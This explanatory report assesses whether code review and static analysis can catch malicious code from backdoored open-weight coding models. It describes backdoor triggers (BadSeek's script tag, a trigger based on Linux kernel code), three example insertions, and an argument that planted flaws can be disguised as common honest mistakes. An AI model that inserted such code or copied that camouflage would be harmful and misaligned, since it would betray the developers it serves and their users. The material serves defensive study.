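# Human code review and static analysis as defenses against malicious code inserted by a coding model

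## What is the threat, and why are review and scanning expected to stop it?

A coding model is a large language model that writes and edits code when a developer describes a feature or points to a bug. Some companies keep their models on their own servers and sell access to them. Others publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The download is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that store what the model learned in training. Separate software uses these numbers to compute an answer to each request.

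Users can adapt open-weight models to their own needs and run them on their own machines, which suits organizations that cannot send their code elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the most capable ones were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Luria (2026) writes in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* that Chinese models alone accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and that the company behind the coding tool Cursor built its own model on a Chinese one. A programmer can therefore depend on an open-weight model without having chosen one.

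A backdoored model is one that somebody has altered to misbehave under certain conditions and act normally otherwise. The condition that switches on the hidden behavior is called the trigger. It can be a fixed word in the request or a feature of the task, such as the project a file belongs to. When the hidden behavior is to add code that harms the user or their software, that code is called a malicious insertion.

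### Why a genuine download can carry a backdoor

An attacker can also hide ordinary malware in a model's files so that it runs as soon as somebody loads them. Malware scanners are the first line of defense against this. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this malware from a backdoor in the weights, where there is no program to find. A model with this kind of backdoor has learned something like a conditional instruction, and it behaves normally under almost all other conditions.

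Confirming that the download is authentic does not help much either. Publishers often post a checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which users can recompute and compare. A match shows that the file arrived as the publisher released it, including any backdoor the publisher put there. As Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, a checksum supplied with a malicious model does not establish that the model is benign. Running the model on one's own servers keeps private data away from the publisher, but it does not remove a backdoor from the weights.

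People other than the original publisher could also tamper with a model, since many download one, adjust it for some purpose and upload the result. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns in its report on attacks against AI systems that attackers can offer maliciously designed models to developers who build on other people's work. It cites research in which backdoors survived both later adjustment by users and additional safety training.

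Ideally, one could inspect a model's weights for backdoors, but Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) note in *Kerkoporta* that nobody can read weights the way one reads source code, and that no established procedure certifies a downloaded model as free of backdoors. Microsoft reports that its backdoor scanner works, with few false alarms, on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same fixed output. It has more difficulty with backdoors that make a model generate open-ended insecure code, which are the concern here.

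Tanveer's scanner illustrates a different difficulty, because it did not clear any model for use. Tanveer ran it on 22 models, five of them backdoored. It labeled four of the five "backdoored" and rated the fifth, along with all 17 clean models, "suspicious". A check is judged by its detection rate, which is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases it flags. If only "backdoored" counts as a flag, the scanner's detection rate is 80% and its false alarm rate is zero. If "suspicious" counts too, both rates are 100%.

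The remaining option is to check the output. Whatever the weights conceal, a malicious insertion must eventually appear as code, which people and programs can read. NIST similarly advises treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the system so that attacker-controlled output does less damage. For a software team, the obvious way to follow that advice is to rely on the checks it already has.

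### The path of a change

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding model for a new checkout page. The model returns the code as text or edits the project's files directly. The developer looks it over, runs it to check that the page works, and asks for corrections. A coding agent is a model connected to software that carries out its commands. Its actions often run with the same permissions as the user's, as Syros and colleagues point out, so some code may run before anyone reviews it.

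When the page works, the developer opens a pull request, a proposed change to the codebase that others can check before the team merges it. *About pull requests*, from the code-hosting company GitHub, lists catching bugs before they reach the main version as one reason to use them. Reviewers see the lines added and removed, and GitHub's *Pull requests* describes a separate tab with the results of automated checks.

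Those automated checks can detect different things. Tests run the program and compare what it does with what it should do. A checkout page that takes payments correctly will pass them even if it also does something else that no test checks. Static analysis inspects code without running it, either by matching the code against fixed rules or by tracing data through the program, for example to see whether text typed by a visitor reaches the database unfiltered. Many such tools label their findings with numbers from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard list of types of software weakness. CWE-416, for example, is the use of memory that the program has already released. Other scanners compare a program's dependencies, the outside software packages it downloads and uses, with lists of packages known to be vulnerable or malicious.

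In code review, someone other than the author reads the change. A project can require this. UC Davis' *Practice #12*, part of the university's guidance for developers, describes settings that block code from production until one or more teammates approve it. Not every project uses such settings, and people do not read every change. A team may also use an AI reviewer, a language model that reads the change and comments on it or approves it. After approval, the team merges the change, a build system assembles the program with its dependencies, and the company releases it to customers.

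Official guidance supports the belief that this sequence will stop malicious code. NIST's *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), a draft framework for secure software development, defines code review as a person looking directly at the code to find issues, and code analysis as the use of tools for the same purpose. One of its examples of good practice is to "use expert reviewers to check code for backdoors and other malicious content". The neighboring example uses static analysis for a different purpose, to find vulnerabilities and breaches of the organization's coding standards, with a person reviewing the results. P-SSCRM's *P.4.1 Security code review*, part of a framework for managing risks in the software supply chain, explicitly includes AI-generated code. It calls manual review "essential for finding vulnerabilities injected with malicious intent" and treats automated tools as a useful supplement.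 UC Davis likewise says that static analysis does not replace manual work, since the tools may raise many false alarms and only a person fully understands the context of a flaw.

Under these recommendations, then, human reviewers are mainly responsible for finding deliberate sabotage. But a recommendation to look for backdoors is not evidence that reviewers will find them.

### Two demonstrations

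In early 2025 a programmer released BadSeek, an open-weight coding model with a deliberate backdoor, and explained its purpose in *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025). BadSeek is a nearly identical version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It added a script tag to the web pages it wrote, but was meant to act like the original on other tasks. A script tag makes a visitor's browser fetch a program from a given address and run it, and in this case the address belonged to the programmer. On a real site, whoever controls such an address could read what visitors type into the page and could replace the program long after the page had gone live.

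The BadSeek article considers several ways a user might hope to detect this, including the claim that "we'll catch it in code review". It gives two replies. First, the attack may succeed in a test environment, or on the machine of a developer who tries the code before any review. Second, the claim assumes that the insertion is obvious, when it could be as small as one wrong character in a package name. Both replies are sound, but they only describe what could happen. The article contains no experiment with reviewers, and its own script tag, which points to an unfamiliar address, is much easier to see than a misspelling.

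The author also doubts that testing the model in advance would work. Someone could make the hidden behavior appear only in a particular type of application, so that large numbers of trial requests would reveal nothing. Comparing the weights with those of the original model requires a clean original. Even with one, the differences are unreadable, and a dishonest publisher could explain them as small improvements.

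In July 2026, Mada (2026) reported a larger demonstration in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, backdooring five open-weight models, two from Alibaba and one each from OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. The trigger was the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, rather than a secret word. Each test prompt contained a bug report, the faulty code and a request to repair it. Mada gave every model the same 941 prompts, 613 with code from the Linux kernel and 328 with code from elsewhere, including other operating systems written in the same programming language.

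With all five models, every kernel fix contained one extra line, no other fix did, and the requested repair was always correct. The models had not simply memorized a list of files, because 463 of the kernel prompts concerned files they had not seen in training. But those prompts covered only four files, so they were less varied than a reader might assume. The two repairs that Mada prints in full are also to functions of about six lines, much simpler than a lot of real kernel work.

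The extra line was harmless and only wrote the word "Hacked" to the system's log. Mada argues that a reviewer who asks only whether the bug is fixed will see a correct patch and approve it, and lists passing review among the dangers of such models. But no reviewer took part in the experiment. A kernel maintainer who read the line would very likely question it, while a line built to do damage would not be so conspicuous. The experiment shows that a backdoor can activate reliably on its target and stay inactive elsewhere, which makes it harder to vet a model by trying it out. It did not measure how often review or static analysis would detect the inserted code.

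Mada's employer, AISLE, also has a commercial interest. It sells an AI system that finds and fixes vulnerabilities, and the article closes by offering that product to organizations considering open-weight models on isolated networks. This interest doesn't cast doubt on the counts, but it is a reason to judge them separately from the article's claims about what reviewers would do.

### Three example insertions

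"Malicious code" is too broad a category for judging whether a check would work. Three small changes to the shop's checkout page serve as concrete examples.

The first is an added script source, as in BadSeek, where one extra line loads a program from an outside address. Web pages routinely load outside programs for payments, maps or visitor statistics, so the line looks normal. It is harmful because of who controls the address, and the program at that address is not part of the pull request.

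The second is a substituted dependency. The shop's software needs a package, and the model writes the name of a different one, perhaps differing by a single letter. Here too the harmful code is outside the change, so the reviewer sees only a name. The harm can come sooner than with the script, because a package can run code on the developer's machine during installation.

The third example, a weakened security setting, brings in no foreign code. Many sites send browsers a list of the addresses from which a page may load programs, and the model might add an address that doesn't belong there. It might also switch off the check that confirms the identity of the server handling the payment. Neither change does harm until an attacker exploits it. BadSeek's download page, titled *Backdoored Model*, lists loosened settings of this sort among the intended behaviors, along with importing an outside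 package. NIST's draft framework has a separate practice for settings, in which an organization defines a secure baseline and tests against it. A team with a written baseline can compare the model's change with it.

The weakened setting also shows why a vulnerability and a malicious insertion can be hard to tell apart. A vulnerability is a weakness in code that an attacker can exploit, whether or not anyone intended it. A hurried developer may switch off the identity check to get past an error message and forget to switch it back on. A backdoored model may write exactly the same line, so the code alone doesn't show whether the weakness was intended. A scanner with a rule about that setting can flag the line whether a developer or a model wrote it. The added script source is harder to flag, because that line may contain no recognized mistake.

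Flawed code is therefore poor evidence of a backdoor. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reported that Qwen3-Coder, a later Alibaba model, was 19% more likely to produce a hackable application when the request named a US defense contractor as the customer instead of a Chinese one. The finding comes from Luria's company, Hirundo, which offers a modified version of the model as the remedy. The gap is worrying whatever its cause, but it doesn't show whether anyone at Alibaba intended it or whether it is a by-product of the training data. A single insecure application would be even weaker evidence, because untampered coding models also write insecure code.

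## How many vulnerabilities does AI-written code contain when nobody planted them?

In 2021 Hammond Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot on 89 scenarios built around the most dangerous weaknesses on the CWE list. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable, as Andročec recounts in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026). That figure, which researchers still quote, describes one early tool on deliberately risky tasks. Later audits have mostly found rates of roughly 10% to 50%, and much of that spread comes from differences in the researchers' methods.

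### How an audit arrives at its figure

An auditor can get AI-written code by prompting every model with the same tasks or by collecting code that people have already published. Published code is closer to real use, but leaves some doubt about which parts a model wrote. The auditor then runs a scanner over the code, has an expert read it, or tests whether attacks on the running program succeed. The result is the share found vulnerable, and it matters whether that is a share of files, working programs or whole applications.

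Schreiber and Tippe's *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) audits code published on GitHub with comments crediting an AI tool, such as "by ChatGPT". A search in February 2024 left 7,703 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files after filtering, most of them credited to ChatGPT, and 7,117 were usable. CodeQL, GitHub's static analyzer, reported at least one weakness with a CWE number in 861 of the usable files, or 12.1%. The rate was 16% or more for Python, about 9% for JavaScript and lower still for TypeScript.

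The figure could be this low for reasons that have little to do with how well ChatGPT writes code. Many published files do nothing an attacker could exploit, programmers may have corrected the code before uploading it, and CodeQL reports only flaws it has rules for. The figure could also be too high, because Schreiber and Tippe counted everything below the comment as AI-written. The median distance from the comment to the first finding was 43 lines, so some of the flaws may be the programmers' own.

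The number of vulnerabilities found can vary several-fold depending on who or what checks the code. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an earlier test of Copilot's code, CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of samples, while manual inspection found it in 74%. An AI reviewer can instead inflate the count. For *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) collected nine office scripts from three chatbots and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to list up to five vulnerabilities in each. It listed five for every script, 45 in total. Kahn and Hastings conclude that every script contained exploitable vulnerabilities, but they didn't try to exploit any, and the merged list of findings includes dead code. A model allowed to name five problems may name five in almost any script, and the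 study had no secure scripts for comparison.

A working exploit is much better evidence. For *BaxBench* (2025), models wrote backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server, and researchers attacked the ones that functioned correctly. On average, they broke into more than half of each model's correct programs. The rate is high partly because backends take input from strangers and offer several places to attack. An audit cited in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) found a vulnerability in more than 90% of 200 applications that people had built by describing what they wanted to an AI. Size also helps explain these results, since larger programs have more chances to contain at least one mistake.

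Andročec's own experiment also used whole applications. He gave 100 specifications to two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, once with an added paragraph of security requirements and once without. He ran the same set of scanners on all 400 resulting applications. After he set aside 832 likely false alarms, 6,721 findings remained, an average of 16.8 per application, and every application had at least three. But Andročec did not confirm that any of the findings were exploitable, and many concerned missing protections rather than outright vulnerabilities.

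### The same model in four audits

The choice of task may matter most. Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, had 12 models write 63,684 programs for 899 tasks and ran security tests on the results. Among working programs, the task accounted for 57% of the variation in whether the code was insecure, compared with 6% for the model that wrote it.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested six leading coding agents on deliberately hard tasks in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. They took 150 known vulnerabilities, mostly from public projects, removed the code around each one and asked the agents to write it again from a description that never mentioned security. The agents produced working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks, but no agent produced code that was both working and secure for more than 25%. Some of the security tests depended on rules missing from the description, such as which data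 a response should withhold, so agents failed those tests partly because they didn't guess the rules.

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of code from real C and C++ projects and had agents fill the gap. They kept the task the same and changed only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was written safely or unsafely.

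All of these audits except Andročec's and the older ones included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, so its results show how much the measured vulnerability rate can change with the audit method.

| Audit | What GPT-5.6 Sol had to write | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Programs for 899 security-sensitive tasks | 8% of working programs were insecure |
| Santos de Moura and colleagues | Single functions for 119 tasks | 13% of all attempts worked but were insecure |
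| Sun and colleagues | Missing code, with safe code nearby | 9% of attempts failed to build or had the flaw |
| Sun and colleagues | Missing code, with unsafe code nearby | 58% of attempts failed to build or had the flaw |
| Wu and colleagues | Code that had once contained a known vulnerability | 72% of working solutions were insecure |

A team can best estimate its own rate from the audit whose tasks most resemble its work, since no single number in the table is the model's true rate. A team with an old codebase full of weaknesses should expect one of the higher figures.

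### Whether newer models do better

Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models from seven families, covering three generations of each. Every model attempted each task 100 times, producing 380,800 programs in all, and the researchers ran each program on an input designed to trigger the weakness being tested. In every family, the newest flagship produced working and secure code more often than the oldest one. OpenAI's models improved the most, with the share of attempts that worked but were insecure falling from 30% for GPT-4o to 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Among the newest flagships, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest share, at 28%.

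Some of this improvement may not be real, because the test tasks are older than most of the models and could have been in their training data. Some weaknesses also persisted or came back. Almost every model still copied text into a log without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheaper model, did worse than its predecessor on most of the 16 most troublesome weaknesses. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an audit by Wessling in which 45% of samples failed security tests and newer and larger models did no better. Santos de Moura and colleagues' result is probably the better guide to current models, because they tested several generations on the same tasks.

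Open-weight models were not consistently less secure in that study, and all five open-weight families improved. Rahman and colleagues found a much larger difference: 24% to 60% of the working programs from open-weight models were insecure, compared with 6% of those from Claude Opus 5. But their open-weight models include DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which is small and old. Size may explain part of the difference. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that the smaller model was less secure in eight of the nine cases where a flagship and its smaller sibling differed significantly. Someone who runs a small model of about BadSeek's size on their own machine should therefore expect many unintentional vulnerabilities.

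### How honest mistakes cover for planted ones

A planted weakness such as the weakened setting can pass for an honest mistake, and the more common that mistake is, the more plausible the explanation.

Some programs check the signature on a login token but accept signing methods they should refuse. Across the 32 models, Santos de Moura and colleagues found this flaw in 73% of working Go programs and only 4% of working Python programs, where the usual library makes the programmer name the method. If, hypothetically, one model in a thousand were backdoored to write this flaw every time, then by Bayes' rule, seeing it once in a Go program would raise the probability that the model is backdoored from 0.1% to about 0.14%. Seeing it once in a Python program would raise the probability to about 2.4%. The exact rates are uncertain because the study had only one or two tasks for several of the weaknesses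 it tested, but an attacker would clearly do better to imitate the common mistake.

Rahman and colleagues found that for 86% of the insecure working programs, the model's other attempts at the same task were all insecure too. This suggests that asking for the same program several times would not work well as a way to tell a backdoor from an honest mistake, because the code is often insecure every time even when nobody planted a backdoor.

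Unsafe code already in a project may also innocently explain a new vulnerability. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, all five agents wrote less secure code when similar code in the project was unsafe, by 35 percentage points on average. When the researchers asked three of the agents to explain their insecure code, about three quarters of the answers cited similar code elsewhere in the project. These answers may not give the real cause, but the controlled comparison also suggests that the similar code influenced the agents.

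A model's failure to mention a flaw isn't suspicious either. Claude Opus 5.5 warned of the problem in 12% of its insecure solutions, and GPT-6 Astra never did, although both could usually find the bug when asked to review their work. An honest model may even spread a malicious insertion by copying a weakness that a backdoored model left in the project.

People make these mistakes too. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 human-written functions with AI versions written from the same descriptions. In Python and Java, scanners reported more security problems in the AI versions, but in C they reported more of the severe problems in the human code. A severe flaw in C code therefore doesn't indicate that a model wrote it, much less that the model was backdoored.

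Honest mistakes also add to the findings that somebody has to review. In Andročec's experiment, the applications built without the security paragraph averaged about 20 findings each. The largest category was security misconfiguration, with 2,503 of the 6,721 findings, and a deliberately weakened setting would usually fall into it. A busy developer could easily dismiss one more such finding. This is an inference, since Andročec planted no vulnerabilities and did not test whether anyone overlooked a finding.

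Only 699 findings were rated high severity, and 542 of those concerned outdated or vulnerable packages. That leaves 157 in the applications' own code, fewer than one for every two applications. A team that starts with these findings will soon reach a planted weakness if the scanner rates it high, so an attacker needs one that the scanner misses or rates low.

Even then, mistaking a planted flaw for an accident protects the model that wrote it more than it protects the flaw. A team that fixes every finding will remove the planted flaw along with the accidental ones, without deciding which was which. But the team will have no particular reason to stop using the model, which can insert another flaw in the next change.

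### Where the cover is thin

Of the three changes to the shop's checkout page, the weakened setting is the easiest to mistake for an ordinary error. Missing or implicit checks of a server's identity are among the 17 types of problem on Kahn and Hastings' merged list. Andročec's scanners often reported missing security headers, which are browser instructions that include the list of allowed script addresses. Leaving out the whole list would make a model look careless, but adding a stranger's address to an existing list would be harder to excuse, because somebody could ask whose address it is.

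Asking the same question exposes the added script source. Rahman and colleagues observe that insecure AI-written code typically lacks something, such as a check on what a visitor typed. An honest omission doesn't produce a working link to an unknown server. If honest models added such a link to one program in a thousand, a rate chosen only for illustration, the earlier calculation would put the probability of a backdoor at about 50%. This assumes that somebody notices the line and questions the address.

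A substituted dependency falls in between. Honest agents often install packages that nobody requested. Where Andročec's specifications involved no user accounts, 17 of 38 applications still declared a package for logins or sessions when the prompt had no security paragraph, and 36 of 38 did when it had one. With the paragraph, the average number of packages an application directly declared also rose from about three to more than six. An extra package is therefore not suspicious in itself. A wrong name is more suspicious, but models sometimes invent package names, and Improta and colleagues count invented libraries among the errors that reviewers have not learned to expect. A developer who notices the wrong name may reasonably conclude that the model made it up.

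## Do developers notice insecure code suggested by an assistant?

A planted weakness has to get past the developer who asked for the code, even if it looks like an honest mistake. Most experiments on whether developers notice insecure suggestions have used ordinary assistants, whose flaws were accidental. These experiments are still relevant because a developer who overlooks an accidental weakness will probably overlook the same weakness when it is deliberate.

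### Two early experiments that seem to disagree

The best-known experiment is *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues. They gave 47 people, mostly students, five programming tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Thirty-three, chosen at random, had an assistant based on Codex, an early family of OpenAI coding models, and the other 14 worked without it. Everyone could search the web, had up to two hours, and knew the problems were security-related. Two of the researchers then judged whether each answer worked and whether it was secure.

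| Task | Language | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | Python | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | Python | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | Python | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | JavaScript | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number as text | C | 21% | 14% |

These percentages include secure answers that did not work properly. The remaining answers were insecure, only partly secure or impossible to judge.

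The assisted participants did worse on four of the five tasks, and the recordings show how. On the signing task, the usual error was a poor source of randomness, which came with the library the assistant had chosen. The documentation of such libraries often warns that they are insecure, but a person who accepts a finished answer has little reason to read it. One participant received insecure code that failed to run because a line was missing, worked out the line from the error message, wrote some tests, and submitted the code when it passed them. On the file task, the assistant's code typically checked that a file's path began with the right folder name, but not whether the path led somewhere else. People who got this right either already knew about the problem or found it by searching the web.

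The C task is a weak test of the assistant's influence because the assistant often answered in the wrong programming language and nobody copied its output directly.

The overall result is also less certain than the paper's abstract suggests. When Perry and colleagues combined the five tasks and adjusted for experience, the assistant's effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the database task, which tested for SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in ordinary input. According to the text, 36% of assisted participants and 7% of the others wrote vulnerable code. The results table puts the second figure at 21%, or three people out of 14, which fits the other totals better. With three people instead of one, the difference could easily be due to chance. The encryption result is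 more convincing, since 51% of assisted participants wrote insecure code, compared with 14% of the others.

Perry and colleagues asked participants to rate how secure each of their answers was, then compared the ratings with the researchers' own verdicts. On every task, the assisted group rated its answers higher on average, although they were often less secure. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. The 2.0 average means little by itself because it comes from only two participants. The higher ratings across all the tasks are better evidence of overconfidence than any single comparison.

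Participants who trusted the assistant less also tended to write more secure code. Distrust may have made them check more carefully, or the more skilled programmers may have been more skeptical. Participants who wrote secure answers did more than accept or reject suggestions, as 87% of those answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced. On the encryption task, people with security experience copied 9% of the assistant's outputs, while people without it copied 22%. One participant, unsure about a detail of the signing task, said "I'll trust my AI for now" and decided to test it later.

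In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) concluded, more reassuringly, that students with a coding assistant produced severe security bugs at a rate no more than 10% above that of students without one. They asked 58 students to write a shopping-list program in C over two weeks. Half had an assistant, based on a smaller Codex model, that suggested code as they typed. Three of the researchers read all the submissions and marked every security bug, which took 66 hours of work in total.

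The researchers chose 10% as the tolerance for their statistical test, and the result indicates that any increase was probably smaller than that. The assisted students had fewer severe bugs per line of code than the others, but slightly more per function (a small, separately testable piece of a program). They had 2.21 severe bugs per function that compiled, compared with 2.09 for the others.

The language probably explains part of the difference between the two experiments. C requires programmers to manage memory by hand, and both groups of students made so many mistakes with it that a modest effect of the assistant would be hard to see. Sandoval makes this point in a later article, *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* (2026), and adds that the answer could be the opposite for the server side of a web application. The tasks also differed, because encrypting or signing a message securely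 depends on choosing the right library and settings, while implementing a shopping list in C does not. People can look up those choices, but an assistant that offers a ready-made answer removes the need to.

The studies also measured security differently. Perry and colleagues judged each answer as a whole, so one bad setting could make it insecure. Sandoval and colleagues mainly counted bugs per line, and one more accepted flaw barely changes that figure. The first measure is more informative about malicious insertions, because an attacker may need only one flaw. The results conflict less than they seem to, since Perry and colleagues saw no clear harm on their own C task either.

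Sandoval and colleagues also traced where the bugs came from. Participants in the assisted group had written 63% of their bugs themselves and accepted 36% from suggestions, roughly in proportion to how much of the code came from each source. The assisted students' code was no worse overall, but they did not filter the suggestions well. Twenty-four of the 29 assisted students had the same memory bug in their final program, and for 17 of them the bug had appeared in a suggestion before it appeared in their own file.

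### What newer experiments show

Both of these Codex models are obsolete. At least three more studies of developers, published in 2026, used Copilot with GPT-4o, the free and paid versions of Google's Gemini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have replaced these too. The audits showed that newer models generally make fewer security mistakes, but that does not mean developers have become better at catching them.

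The largest of the three is *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), by Jost, Horstmann and colleagues. They hired 159 developers through a freelancing site to write the login and link-saving features of a web application in Python, with free Gemini, paid Gemini or no AI. Each working solution scored one point for each of five common vulnerabilities it avoided. The average was 1.8 without AI, 2.1 with the free version and 2.3 with the paid one. The differences were not statistically significant, though the paid version's advantage came close. This experiment therefore does not support the worry that assistants would do more harm in web code than in C, at least with a newer assistant.

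The results varied widely by vulnerability. About 10% of the Gemini users' solutions allowed SQL injection, compared with 21% of the others, and 19% stored passwords insecurely, compared with 40%. But around 95% of solutions, with or without Gemini, let a hostile website send requests in a logged-in user's name. Only four participants mentioned addressing this problem, and Gemini evidently did not prompt the others to think of it.

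Developers were overconfident even without an assistant. All three groups rated the security of their own work between 5.2 and 5.5 on a seven-point scale, although the average solution avoided about two of the five vulnerabilities. Perry and colleagues may still be right that an assistant makes people more confident.

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, had 44 professional developers each do one Java task with Copilot and another without it. One of the tasks was to open a secure connection to a server, where a common mistake is to accept any server without checking its identity. Copilot helped participants write working code but did not significantly improve their use of the security features. Many didn't realize that their finished code was insecure, even though the researchers had told them in advance that they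 would evaluate security.

In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues watched 14 professional engineers work with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The engineers could choose between adding a feature, setting up a new project and fixing a bug. The task descriptions didn't mention security, but each task had a security problem. Only two engineers caught one. The first noticed that a function for updating user profiles took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The second asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, and it pointed out ways to overload the service that the engineer had not thought of.

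Two out of 14 is not strictly a detection rate, because the engineers worked on different tasks, the AI wrote different code for each of them, and there was no comparison group. Some may also have cared less than usual, and one said he would not have been satisfied with the same result in his job. However, every participant had just discussed security with the researchers in an interview, which should have made them more alert than on an ordinary day.

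The second engineer's method of asking the model about its own code is reasonable if its mistakes are accidental, but a backdoored model might give a falsely reassuring answer.

Developers in these experiments rarely mentioned security to the assistant. Two participants in Perry and colleagues' study mentioned it in a prompt, as did two in Mousavi and colleagues'. None of the 14 engineers mentioned it in their first prompt, including those who had just described the relevant risks in the interview.

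Developers describe their own habits quite differently. In *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 software professionals, who generally distrusted AI suggestions and said they checked them much as they would check a person's code. Bappy and colleagues heard similar accounts, including from an engineer who said he treated the AI as a slightly junior colleague whom he trusted, "but not 100%". Engineers who talked this way did not consistently ask for secure code while working. Companies should therefore not put much weight on what developers say about whether they check AI-written code.

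All of these flaws were accidental. Bappy and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Serafini and colleagues deliberately made ChatGPT's answers insecure. Developers often trusted the altered answers, including a suggestion to scramble passwords with MD5, a method broken long ago. Security reminders and guidelines reduced the use of the insecure code. This suggests that some of the failure comes from inattention, which a team can address.

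### An experiment with a backdoored assistant

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) came closest to the threat that concerns a software team. The assistant in the study ran on a backdoored model. In the title, "poisoned" means that somebody has corrupted the model through its training data.

The researchers first surveyed 238 people online, most of them students with some paid programming experience. One quiz asked respondents to point out the vulnerable lines in two short pieces of code. About 41% found the flaw in how one piece handled a security key, 18% found the flaw in the other's encryption, and only 8% found both. Unlike a developer accepting a suggestion, these respondents knew there was something to find. In an email follow-up, 92% of those who replied had never heard of poisoning attacks on coding assistants.

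Oh and colleagues then recruited 30 professional developers from three companies, with an average of ten years' programming experience. The researchers divided them into three groups of ten, each with four people who worked mainly in cybersecurity. One group had an assistant that wrote a whole piece of code from a description in English. Another had a completion tool that suggested the next fragment as the developer typed. Both tools used the backdoored model, and ordinary requests for help with the tasks were enough to trigger the backdoor. The last group had no assistant but could use the web. No participant knew about the backdoor.

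Participants did three tasks in Python. For the encryption task, they had to store social security numbers securely. The backdoored model suggested a weak encryption mode and a key written into the code, where anyone who obtained the code could read it. The database task was to fetch student records, and the model suggested a query that allowed SQL injection. The last task was to look up a website's IP address by running a system command, and the model suggested a setting that would let an attacker add further commands.

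In the table, "accepted" includes people whose vulnerability came from the planted suggestion, while "vulnerable" also includes people who introduced it another way.

| Weakness | Code generator: accepted | Code generator: vulnerable | Completion tool: accepted | Completion tool: vulnerable | No tool: vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 90% | 100% | 40% | 80% | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% | 80% | 30% | 30% | 11% |
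| SQL injection | 90% | 90% | 30% | 80% | 90% |
| Added system commands | 70% | 70% | 30% | 50% | 20% |

Depending on the weakness, 70% to 90% of the developers with the code generator accepted the attacker's planted code. The two encryption figures for the group without a tool are out of nine people, because one did not finish that task.

Nine of the ten participants who had no tool also wrote a database query that allowed SQL injection, the same number as with the code generator. The tenth apparently avoided the flaw by luck. This participant reported changing the code several times to remove errors and making it secure unintentionally. The backdoor did not measurably increase the number of vulnerable programs on this task, but it would still have given the attacker a weakness in a known form.

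The backdoor had a much larger effect on the choice of encryption mode, where eight of ten people with the code generator wrote vulnerable code, compared with one of nine without a tool. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 0.5% of the time. The gap on the system-command task, seven people against two, is less certain, because chance alone would produce one at least that large about 7% of the time.

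Developers without an assistant did better for reasons other than greater knowledge of security. Several found the same web page, whose sample code happened to use a secure encryption mode and a random key. On the system-command task, eight of the ten were safe because they left the dangerous setting off, which is the default. The backdoored model removed that protection by turning the setting on.

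### Noticing, refusing and accepting

Acceptance rates don't exactly measure whether developers notice insecure code, because developers can avoid it for other reasons. The ten developers with the code generator had 40 chances to accept a planted weakness, counting the two in the encryption task separately, and they accepted 33. Four of the seven refusals came from people who had not used the tool's code for that task. One of them doubted that the tool worked reliably and said he would otherwise have been happy to use it. Another didn't want its first answer to stop her from thinking of alternatives. They avoided the weakness for these reasons, without having spotted it.

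In the remaining three of the 40 cases, a participant replaced or repaired the insecure part. One participant changed the encryption mode but kept the fixed key. Another, a security specialist, repaired the database query and added a filter to the system command. Oh and colleagues count the filter as secure, but it rejects only two characters, so an attacker could still add a command after a semicolon. The specialist also recognized the problem with the fixed key and tried to generate a random one, but ran into errors and accepted the planted key for lack of time.

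Most of the others accepted the code because its output looked right. They typed a short description, skimmed the result for its logic, ran it and submitted it. These checks can't reveal any of the planted weaknesses, since badly encrypted text looks as scrambled as well-encrypted text and an insecure database query returns the right records. Four of the ten had little confidence that they understood the code they submitted. The tool also made the work feel easy, and all ten rated the system-command task "very easy".

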